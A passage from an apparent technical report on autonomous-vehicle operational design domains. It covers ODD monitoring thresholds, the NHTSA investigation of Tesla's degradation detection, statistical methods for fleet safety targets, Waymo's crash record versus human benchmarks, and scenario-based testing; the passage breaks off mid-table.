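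Adding numerical limits to the ODD would not necessarily make it safer. A snow limit of 2 centimetres, for example, would not address a thin film of ice on a bridge. But a regulator that approves a boundary this broad relies mostly on the company's driving software and daily decisions, so the DMV could reasonably ask for the thresholds behind those decisions.

### Monitoring a limit during a trip

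Monitoring means repeatedly comparing the conditions around the car with its operational design domain (ODD). ISO left monitoring requirements out of ISO 34503. Khastgir's 2020 specification required an automated system to monitor the attributes of its ODD but didn't say how, so developers have had to design their own monitors.

Suppose the taxi from the example is on a motorway at 80 km/h in rain of 2 mm/h, and the rain is getting heavier. Information about the limit can come from four places:

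- **The car's sensors** measure conditions around the car. A windscreen sensor can estimate the rain, cameras and lidar can estimate visibility, and slipping wheels can reveal a slick surface. The readings are immediate, but they do not extend to the next valley.
- **Weather services** cover the road ahead, sometimes hours in advance. Their figures can be coarse or late, as in the Atlanta floods.
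- **Maps** supply the road type and any standing restrictions. The NDS Association, which publishes a map format for vehicles, lets mapmakers attach permission for a particular automation system to a stretch of road. The permission can depend on the time of day, so a motorway feature might be available only outside peak hours.
- **Dispatchers** can learn of a burst water main or a police request before any map includes it, and can close an area to the whole fleet at once. Privately owned cars with driver assistance have no dispatcher, so the driver has to notice such things.

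These sources will sometimes disagree. If the windscreen sensor reads 2 mm/h of rain and the weather radar shows 3 mm/h, the monitor should use the higher figure to be safe. It should also discard old readings, since a measurement taken ten minutes ago may come from the other side of a storm.

The monitor then compares the figure with a threshold stricter than the real limit, because every instrument has some error. Suppose the rain sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm/h. If the alarm threshold were set at the real limit of 4 mm/h, the monitor would miss rainfall at that limit half the time. With a threshold of 3.5 mm/h, it would miss it only about 5% of the time. However, the taxi would sometimes have to leave the motorway in rain that it could have handled.

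A single threshold can also make the system switch on and off repeatedly. If successive readings are 3.4, 3.6, 3.4, 3.7, 3.3 and 3.6 mm/h, a monitor with one threshold at 3.5 switches five times. Engineers avoid this by setting a lower threshold for re-entry, such as below 2.5 mm/h for five consecutive minutes. The same readings then cause one switch, and the taxi stays off the motorway until the rain has clearly eased.

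*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a car near a boundary crosses it many times without ever detecting it. Its example boundaries are a 250-millisecond limit on communication delay and a 90% limit on humidity. A car outside its ODD may appear to drive normally but be unable to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it has usually stopped. If something then breaks, the car may stop safely only by luck.

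A warning when the taxi crosses a limit is often too late, because it cannot safely stop just anywhere on a motorway. The monitor therefore has to estimate how much time remains before the limit is reached. If rain at 2 mm/h is increasing by 0.15 mm/h every minute, it will reach the 3.5 mm/h threshold in ten minutes. If the next exit is 12 kilometres ahead, the taxi needs nine minutes to reach it at 80 km/h, which leaves one minute to decide. If the exit were 16 kilometres away, the drive would take twelve minutes, and the taxi should have left the motorway earlier. The monitor should therefore run this calculation before the taxi passes each exit.

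This kind of extrapolation fails for a fog bank, because visibility can fall from 500 metres to 50 within a few seconds of driving. The warning has to come from outside the car, perhaps from a roadside weather station or another car in the fleet that has already entered the fog.

The car can also drive more cautiously as it approaches a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitors that make the car do this before normal driving becomes unsafe. Waymo told the Utilities Commission that its system tends to slow down as fog or rain gets heavier.

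### How well monitors recognise conditions

A computer can check readings against the operating limits relatively easily. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against specifications with as many as 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. Getting correct readings is harder, especially for conditions that have no dedicated sensor, such as faded lane markings or a sign hidden by leaves.

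In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could fill this gap without special training. They collected ten photographs of each of 232 conditions and prompted four models to name the condition in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 73% correctly, GPT-4o 72%, and the weakest model, Molmo-72B, 45%.

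The results depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-4o found only 40% of the conditions when the researchers gave it one long list to choose from, but 73% when they split the task among five specialist prompts with explicit reasoning steps. The split version required more than 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions per photograph. Asking the model to recheck its first answers reduced the score to 36%.

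Ünal and colleagues concluded that 73% was too low for a car's onboard sensor. The photographs were also easier than real driving, since most showed daytime scenes and the researchers had picked each one to show its condition clearly. Checking several frames would reduce the 27% miss rate, but a model that misses haze in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The miss rate after three frames would therefore be higher than the 2% expected if errors were independent. Newer models would probably score higher than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, but a moving car would still need the answer within a second or so.

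False alarms also matter, because an unnecessary stop in dense traffic is dangerous. In a second test, on street images with more common features such as roads and standard signs, Gemini found 98% of the features, but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of its reports were wrong. For now, Ünal and colleagues see more promise in offline work, where a person can correct the models' mistakes, such as auditing a route before a service opens.

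*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) shows where such error rates fit in an argument that a driverless truck can leave its ODD safely. The truck must classify each condition correctly, recognise from these classifications that it has left the ODD, and then respond safely. The paper suggests that once the service has started, developers track how often the truck misses snowfall. They would need an independent record of when it snowed, because the truck's log has no entry for snow it never detected.

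### Tesla's degradation detection system

The best-documented monitor in a very large fleet is Tesla's "degradation detection system", which is part of a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. It is meant to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust has reduced what the cameras can see, and to warn the driver in time to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its driver assistance and rely on cameras alone. It also developed the monitor and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

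On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from about 2.4 million, and nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another.

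NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system also failed to detect the problem or warn the driver in time. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

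An alert that late is nearly useless, because a car at 110 km/h covers 61 metres in two seconds and needs about 78 metres to stop on a dry road, even if the driver reacts instantly.

Part of the problem may be that the monitor relies on the cameras. Glare can hide a car from a camera, and the software may have trouble distinguishing the resulting image from one of an empty road. Radar would provide an independent measurement. Software can also detect lost contrast from the images alone, but it has to be trained on examples of fog and glare, and the monitor can lack these just as the system it protects does.

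Tesla's own analysis of the nine crashes, which it gave to NHTSA, found that the updated detection system might have affected three of them had it been installed. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla had said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation caused by glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it still did not know when Tesla had released the updated detection system or which cars had it. Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

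Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to show that the problem is rare, because the count may be too low and nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. The count also leaves out crashes that drivers prevented.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Several cover the measurements an engineer would need to judge any ODD monitor. Tesla must state how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the driver receiving an alert and the system disengaging. It must also list the conditions the system cannot recognise and give counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained.

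NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Tesla may have done so because frequent false alarms annoyed drivers, who tend to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. But a silent yellow message is easier to miss when the warning is correct. The agency also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more missed detections.

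NHTSA also asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements about FSD. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about a video which said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Khastgir's specification recommends preventing drivers from switching on a level 2 feature when conditions are outside its ODD. If a company sets no weather limit, such a lockout cannot stop drivers from using the feature in fog, and safety then depends on the monitor and an attentive driver. Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision, but NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities or that they needed to intervene.

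Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, no reply, recall or closure of the case appears to be public. Tesla may have answered in confidence, since NHTSA allows companies to withhold business information from the public file. The agency is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related and has not yet made a final finding of a defect.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

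Fog and glare are easy to foresee, but ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a car may meet where it operates. In Phoenix, for example, two driverless Waymo cars hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle. If the taxi specification above had applied, the cars could have met all its conditions on road type, rain, visibility and speed. Only a rule about vehicles towed this way would have excluded the event, and a developer who had thought of that could have trained the prediction software to handle them instead.

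Some omissions are avoidable. Guidance from the University of York proposes that an ODD state how often the developer expects each element to occur, including rare ones such as toll booths and police traffic stops. The rolling roadblocks that confused a Waymo car in California are rare in any one car's driving, but drivers there know them well. A developer who had to estimate their frequency would have had to consider them before launch.

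Listing more operating limits helps only up to a point. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-based aircraft landing, points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions in advance. A car can also meet every written limit and still encounter something its models have not learned, such as the rare European traffic sign.

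Whoever writes an ODD must also decide how to treat conditions it does not mention. Forbidding them all is impractical, because every trip includes something nobody listed, such as a mattress on the verge, and no monitor can check for an item without a description of it. Permitting them all could let a car drive into a flood. A workable compromise is to forbid unlisted road types and weather, which maps and instruments can identify, and leave unlisted objects and events to the driving software. Developers can then add statistical novelty detectors, which compare what the car senses with its training data and so can flag hazards that nobody listed.

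## Setting a safety target for a whole fleet

Operating limits cannot rule out every hazard, so a developer has to decide how often it will accept harm from those that remain. The acceptable frequency depends on how far the fleet drives.

### How often a fleet meets a rare hazard

We assume that each driverless taxi drives 50,000 miles a year. This is reasonable because Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 55,000 miles a year for each of the almost 3,800 cars in its May 2026 recall. At 50,000 miles each, Waymo's current 4,488 cars would drive 224 million miles a year, and a million cars would drive 50 billion.

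| Hazard occurs once in | One car | 4,488 cars | 20,000 cars | One million cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | Once in 200 years | 22 times a year | 100 times a year | 5,000 times a year |
| 100 million miles | Once in 2,000 years | Twice a year | 10 times a year | 500 times a year |
| 1 billion miles | Once in 20,000 years | Once in 4.5 years | Once a year | 50 times a year |

A hazard that Waymo's engineers now see about every six months would come up almost ten times a week in a fleet of a million vehicles. If the software handled it correctly 99 times out of 100, it would still fail five times a year.

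Supervised fleets already drive distances on this scale. If each of Tesla's 1.74 million FSD subscribers used the system for 5,000 miles a year (an assumed figure), they would drive 8.7 billion miles a year and meet the once-in-100-million-mile hazard about 87 times. Drivers would catch some of the system's failures, but nobody knows how many.

### A rate per mile or a total of harm

Developers and regulators usually compare automated cars with human drivers by the mile. US traffic crashes killed 1.10 people per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Suppose a regulator requires driverless cars to have at most a fifth of that rate, or 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles. At exactly that rate, Waymo's current fleet would have about one death every two years. A fleet of a million cars would have 110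 deaths a year, compared with 550 if people drove the same distance.

Both fleets meet the target. If a regulator instead capped deaths at 10 a year, the small fleet could operate, but the large one could not until its death rate fell to 0.02 per 100 million miles, 1/55 of the rate for human drivers. Under a fixed cap, the software has to become proportionally safer each time the fleet expands.

The rate is the fairer measure when driverless miles replace human ones. In this example, keeping the large fleet off the road to enforce the ceiling would result in 440 more deaths a year. Total harm matters more when the cars drive miles that nobody would otherwise have driven, such as empty trips between passengers. If a driverless mile carries 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human mile, total injury crashes rise only when more than 82% of the driverless miles are extra. Even if a private driverless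 car drove home empty after every trip, only about half its miles would be extra. Waymo wrongly applies a similar threshold to growth in total driving, arguing that, because its crash rates are more than 80% lower, its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by over 80%.

The choice of measure also depends on who is using it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that a public authority, or a manufacturer launching a new model, may care mainly about whether any accident happens, while a company that pays compensation for each accident cares about how many there are.

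### Miles without a death

A record with no deaths is the easiest to analyse. Let r be the death rate per mile that the fleet must beat and n the number of miles it has driven. If the true rate were r, and every mile carried the same independent risk, the chance of no deaths would be (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). The developer wants that chance to be 5% or less, so that luck is a poor explanation for the record. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r.

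In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's 4,488 taxis would need less than 15 months.

If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The chance of at most one death is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 4.74, and dividing 4.74 by the same rate gives that distance. The table repeats the calculation with newer US rates.

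| Benchmark (deaths per 100 million miles) | Miles needed with no deaths | With one death | With two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (2013, used by RAND) | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million |
| 1.10 (2025) | 272 million | 431 million | 572 million |
| 1.02 (first half of 2026) | 294 million | 465 million | 617 million |

The last rate comes from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. It may rise by the end of the year, as the 2025 rate did, from 1.05 for the first half to 1.10 for the full year.

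A good fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing its first 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

Passing shows only that the fleet beats the benchmark, and a regulator may want to know by how much. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo's present fleet would need 39 years to drive that far. A million cars would need about nine weeks, but about 96 people would die in that time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety in terms of deaths before release, so developers also rely on other evidence, such as simulation.

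### When past miles count

These calculations assume that the fleet will keep driving in the same mix of conditions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) describes road miles as random samples from the operational profile, so a clean record is evidence about safety under the profile in which those miles were driven.

Let pᵢ be the share of miles driven in condition i, and rᵢ the crash rate in that condition. The overall crash rate is the weighted average R = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless taxi has 1 crash per million miles in clear weather and 10 in rain. In a city where it drives 2% of its miles in rain, R = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. In a city where it drives 15% of its miles in rain, R = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.35. The same software would therefore meet a target of 1.5 crashes per million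 miles in the first city but miss it in the second.

An operator that knows both rates can do this calculation before moving, but it has usually recorded too few deaths to know either. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only 5.5 million of them in rain. In the worst case consistent with that record, the entire risk of death comes from driving in rain. The share of miles driven in rain is 7.5 times as high in the second city, so the 275 million miles provide only as much evidence as 37 million miles driven there. The upper limit on the death rate rises from 1.09 to 8.2 per 100 million miles. If the new city also has snow, and the fleet has never driven in any, the old miles set no upper limit on the death rate there.

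A car that drives perfectly on dry roads is unlikely to be deadly in light rain, but engineers judge this from what they know about the car, and its mileage alone does not support that conclusion.

Insurers face the same problem when they price cover for a new city. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) analysed 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Each city received a credibility weight, which is the share of its estimate that comes from its own record rather than from the average of all the cities. With a weight of 0.3, for example, a city with 8 crashes per million miles, in a group averaging 5, would get an estimate of about 5.8 (Jang averages the logarithms of the rates). The actual weights ran from 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate came from the average.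 A newly opened city has a weight of zero, so its estimate comes entirely from the average.

Jang also tried basing each city's estimate most heavily on data from the cities it resembles, judged by features such as road layout, population density and past crashes. Jang calculated that operators would need to be in about twelve cities before the data could show that this works better.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

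A developer normally has reasons to trust a car before it reaches public roads, such as simulation results and checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. Bayesian inference combines that prior belief with the road record. The standard method requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody can justify such a detailed belief. When a fleet has had no deaths, the result can depend heavily on the probabilities that the assessor made up.

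*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses the complete set of probabilities that gives the least confidence in the car while still fitting those beliefs.

Suppose that before road testing, an assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor wants to become 95% sure that the car at least meets the benchmark.

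1. In the worst case, the 90% belongs to a car exactly 100 times safer than the benchmark, and the other 10% belongs to a car just slightly worse than the benchmark. Any other arrangement would make the two easier to tell apart.
2. The starting odds in favour of the safe car are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road record has to multiply the odds by 2.11.
3. Let p be the benchmark rate and ε the rate of the safe car. After n miles without a death, the safe car has had a chance e^(−εn) of producing that record, and the unsafe car e^(−pn). The record therefore multiplies the odds by e^((p − ε)n).
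4. Solving for n gives ln(2.11)/(p − ε), which is about 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million, but 95% means something slightly different in each calculation. In RAND's, it means that a car at the benchmark rate would rarely produce such a clean record, while in the Bayesian one it is the assessor's probability that the car is safe enough.

Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who was 80% sure would need 144 million miles, and one who was 50% sure would need 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. An assessor who was 95% sure would need no road testing. The size of the hoped-for improvement has little effect on the result, since a goal of 20 times safer gives 72 million miles.

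The method becomes much stricter once someone dies. The 90% could then belong to a car that is almost incapable of causing a death, so a death would be very strong evidence that the tested car is not that safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile as an example of the lowest rate any car could achieve. With that floor, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, worked through a case with 43 deaths and found that the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. It defended the difference on public safety grounds. The extra mileage seems excessive for a death that another driver caused, so an assessor would have to decide in advance which deaths count.

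A developer that wants to rely on 69 million miles also has to justify the 90%. Bishop and colleagues give two reasons for modesty, both from expensive spaceflight projects with extensive checks. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

### Expanding a fleet step by step

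Operators usually start with a few cars and add more while the record stays clean. Bishop and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" confidence and calculate how much expansion a clean record can justify. They estimate the probability that a fleet will complete a given amount of future driving without a mishap, rather than estimating a death rate. The assessor chooses what counts as a mishap, such as any injury caused by the driving software.

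Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software will never cause such a mishap, and the fleet has driven T miles without one. If the assessor is wrong, the software contains a dangerous fault. A fault that often causes mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault that very rarely does will probably not cause one for a while longer. The worst case for the next 5T miles lies between the two, at a fault that had about a 31% chance of causing a mishap in the first T miles. The overall probability of no mishap in those 5T miles is then 94%.

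Bishop and colleagues give the example of a small launch in which each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is no worse than one in 100 million kilometres, and each step must have at least a 90% chance of passing without an accident. Under those conditions, accident-free driving supports three times as much future driving. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The fleet has then completed 13 car-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars. The example treats an accident rate of one in 100 million kilometres as zero, which is a fair approximation for the first 100 car-months because it adds only about 1% to the risk over that period.

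A large fleet uses up its allowance quickly. If 100 million clean miles justified another 500 million, 4,488 cars would take more than two years to drive those 500 million miles, and 20,000 cars would take six months. A million cars would take less than four days, which leaves little time to notice a problem before the allowance is used up. A fleet that grows at a steady rate has more time, because with the same fivefold allowance, each year of clean driving supports about another year and a half.

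The argument also depends on conditions that robotaxis only partly meet. The cars and their surroundings must stay the same, so a summer without mishaps is weak evidence of safety in winter. Developers also update the software often, and miles driven before an update count only if the developer can show that it did not make the car less safe. A single mishap destroys the confidence, because the assessor started by believing that none could ever happen. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for vehicles in closed sites such as mines and, on public roads, for only the first stage of a launch.

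When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman warned in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that commercial pressure from its parent company, Alphabet, to expand too fast could produce a bad outcome. He cited the rival operator Cruise as a cautionary tale. At that pace of 50,000 rides a week, Waymo would have needed more than 20 years to drive the roughly 300 million fatality-free miles he considered necessary, compared with less than 18 months at 4 million miles a week.

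### When failures arrive together

The formulas above ignore common-cause failures. Suppose each of 4,488 driverless taxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any day, which averages about 4.5 stuck cars a day. If the failures are independent, between two and seven cars get stuck on most days, and a few tow trucks can handle them. If every failure has one shared cause, the averages per car, per day and per mile are the same, but all 4,488 cars get stuck at once on about one day in 1,000.

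Real fleets fall between these extremes. Let N be the number of cars, p the chance that a given car fails on a given day, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two cars. The average number of failures per day is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For the 4,488 taxis, the standard deviation is 2.1 cars when ρ is zero and 14 when ρ is 0.01.

Adding cars to a fleet reduces the day-to-day variation in failures, relative to the average, when failures are independent, but not when they share a cause. A million cars with the same 1 in 1,000 daily chance of failure would average 1,000 failures a day. If the failures were independent, the standard deviation would be 32, or 3% of the average. If the failures of any two cars had a correlation of 0.01, it would be about 3,160, more than three times the average.

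Clustering also makes a good safety record harder to interpret. In a fleet of a million driverless cars, ordinary crashes might kill 90 people a year, and a shared fault might have a 1 in 20 chance each year of killing another 200. The long-run average would be 100 deaths a year. But there is a 77% chance that the fault would not appear in the first five years, in which case the recorded average would be 90, even after 250 billion miles of driving.

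More cars in the same cities would not help much, because the same rare event would affect them all. For events that affect a whole city, such as a long power cut, it is more useful to measure experience in city-years, the years of operation added up across cities. By the same 3/r rule as before, observing fourteen cities for one year each without a disaster rules out only rates above about one per five city-years.

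Jang accounts for shared software with a term that shifts the crash rate in every city using the same version, and includes separate terms for each city.

A fleet target needs a limit on the harm from any single event as well as a rate per mile. For example, a city could require that no single fault or storm immobilise more cars than the operator can clear in an hour. That limit should not rise because the fleet grows, since ambulances will have no more room to get past stopped cars.

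### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest published record for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Those rates work out to about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

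The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that federal rules require it to send to NHTSA, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts for the counties where it operates. Waymo made four main adjustments to make the two comparable:

- It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, where it had driven too little to make a comparison.
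- It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.
- It raised the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.
- It counted vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice in the human figures, because the human mileage includes both cars.

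The last adjustment, counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes, is easy to miss. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the company look much less safe than it is.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
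|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The benchmark varies far more between cities than Waymo's own rate does. San Francisco shows the largest reduction, mainly because its human crash rate is so high, even though Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix. The overall 82% reduction therefore depends on where Waymo drives. If it drove only in Los Angeles, and crash rates there stayed the same, the reduction would be 65%.

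The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, without using mileage. It notes that its results agree with Waymo's earlier studies, which found especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

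Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. RAND's threshold of 275 million miles is close to Waymo's 271.3 million, but it applies only to a record with no deaths. RAND's benchmark also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, and divides total deaths by the mileage of all vehicles on the road. A fair comparison would have to assign Waymo only a share of each death in a crash with several vehicles, or use a benchmark that counts vehicles in fatal crashes.

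The record for serious injuries is more informative. Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The count is small, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 8.8 crashes, would be an 85% reduction. At most three of these crashes can have been fatal. The result makes it unlikely that Waymo's death rate is higher than that of human drivers, but it does not rule out a rare fault that kills people without first causing many lesser injuries.

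### The dispute over the record

Some critics object that Waymo analyses its own safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the reply that others can check the data, but "no one else has picked up the baton". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has since done its own analysis. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports themselves and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

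The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but the results by city are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Yet Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts for the districts in which its cars drive, so the figures may not conflict. They do suggest that a percentage for a single city deserves little weight.

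The sample size is also disputed. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argued that Waymo's 96 million miles at that time were far too few to judge deaths, which occur about once in 100 million miles of human driving. Waymo has now driven nearly three times as far, which is still too few to judge deaths, as Waymo acknowledges, but enough to judge injuries. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said in ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* that the company had driven enough to compare crash rates directly.

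ArenaEV also objects to the benchmark, because the average human driver may be in an old car without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that comparing with the average shows how its service changes the roads as they are. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used a stricter benchmark, human drivers in recent models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. The reductions relative to all human drivers were only slightly larger. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark still, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

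The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for only a small part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Without it, the human injury-crash rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Empty taxis do not explain the reduction either. They have no occupants to injure, but their airbags still deploy, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

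Waymo's weakest reply concerns changes to its software. It pools data from every version it has used, arguing that smaller samples would give less certain results and that researchers also pool data for features such as automatic emergency braking. This is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but it is less useful to a passenger whose car received a new version last week, because several years of good results could hide a recent decline in safety.

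The record also covers only the conditions in the five areas it came from, none of which has much snow. San Antonio, where the flood carried away an empty taxi, is not one of them, and a crash count based on injuries would not have included that event anyway.

IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage. It concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless fleets.

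## Testing rare and unfamiliar conditions before release

The developer of a new driverless car has no fleet record and cannot drive RAND's 275 million miles before launch. Developers therefore create dangerous situations on purpose, mostly in simulation, a method called scenario-based testing. They also test supervised cars this way, usually against easier targets. Topan, Anand and colleagues give an example in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, a guide from a company that sells simulation tools. In their example, a supervised system should cause at most one serious conflict at unprotected intersections in 20,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours of driving without such a conflict. Because the requirement covers only intersections, engineers can extract those moments from the recordings and simulate only them.

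### From a description to a failure rate

A scenario begins as a sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". Engineers take scenarios from driving logs, crash databases and published studies, or make them up. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper on scenario-based testing describes how engineers turn the sentence into a test by putting it into a machine-readable form and giving each quantity a range, such as 30 to 50 km/h for the car's speed and 10 to 80 metres for the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view. They then pick one value from each range. The test can't show how the car responds outside these ranges, for example when a child comes into view 6 metres ahead.

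NVIDIA's engineers prefer to alter real recordings. They change the car's approach speed, shift the timing of a crossing vehicle or add a van that blocks the view.

Engineers choose a simulator based on the failure they are testing for. To find out whether a car brakes for no reason, engineers can replay a recording to the software and watch for a brake command. The pedestrian test needs a closed-loop simulator, in which braking changes the next camera images.

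Finally, engineers weight the results by how often each condition occurs on real roads. In an example with invented numbers, a driverless taxi's developer runs 1,000 simulations of the pedestrian scenario at each of three viewing distances.

| Pedestrian comes into view at | Share of real encounters | Collisions in 1,000 runs | Share × collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 m | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |
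| 25 to 40 m | 1% | 20 | 0.02% |
| Under 25 m | 0.1% | 400 | 0.04% |

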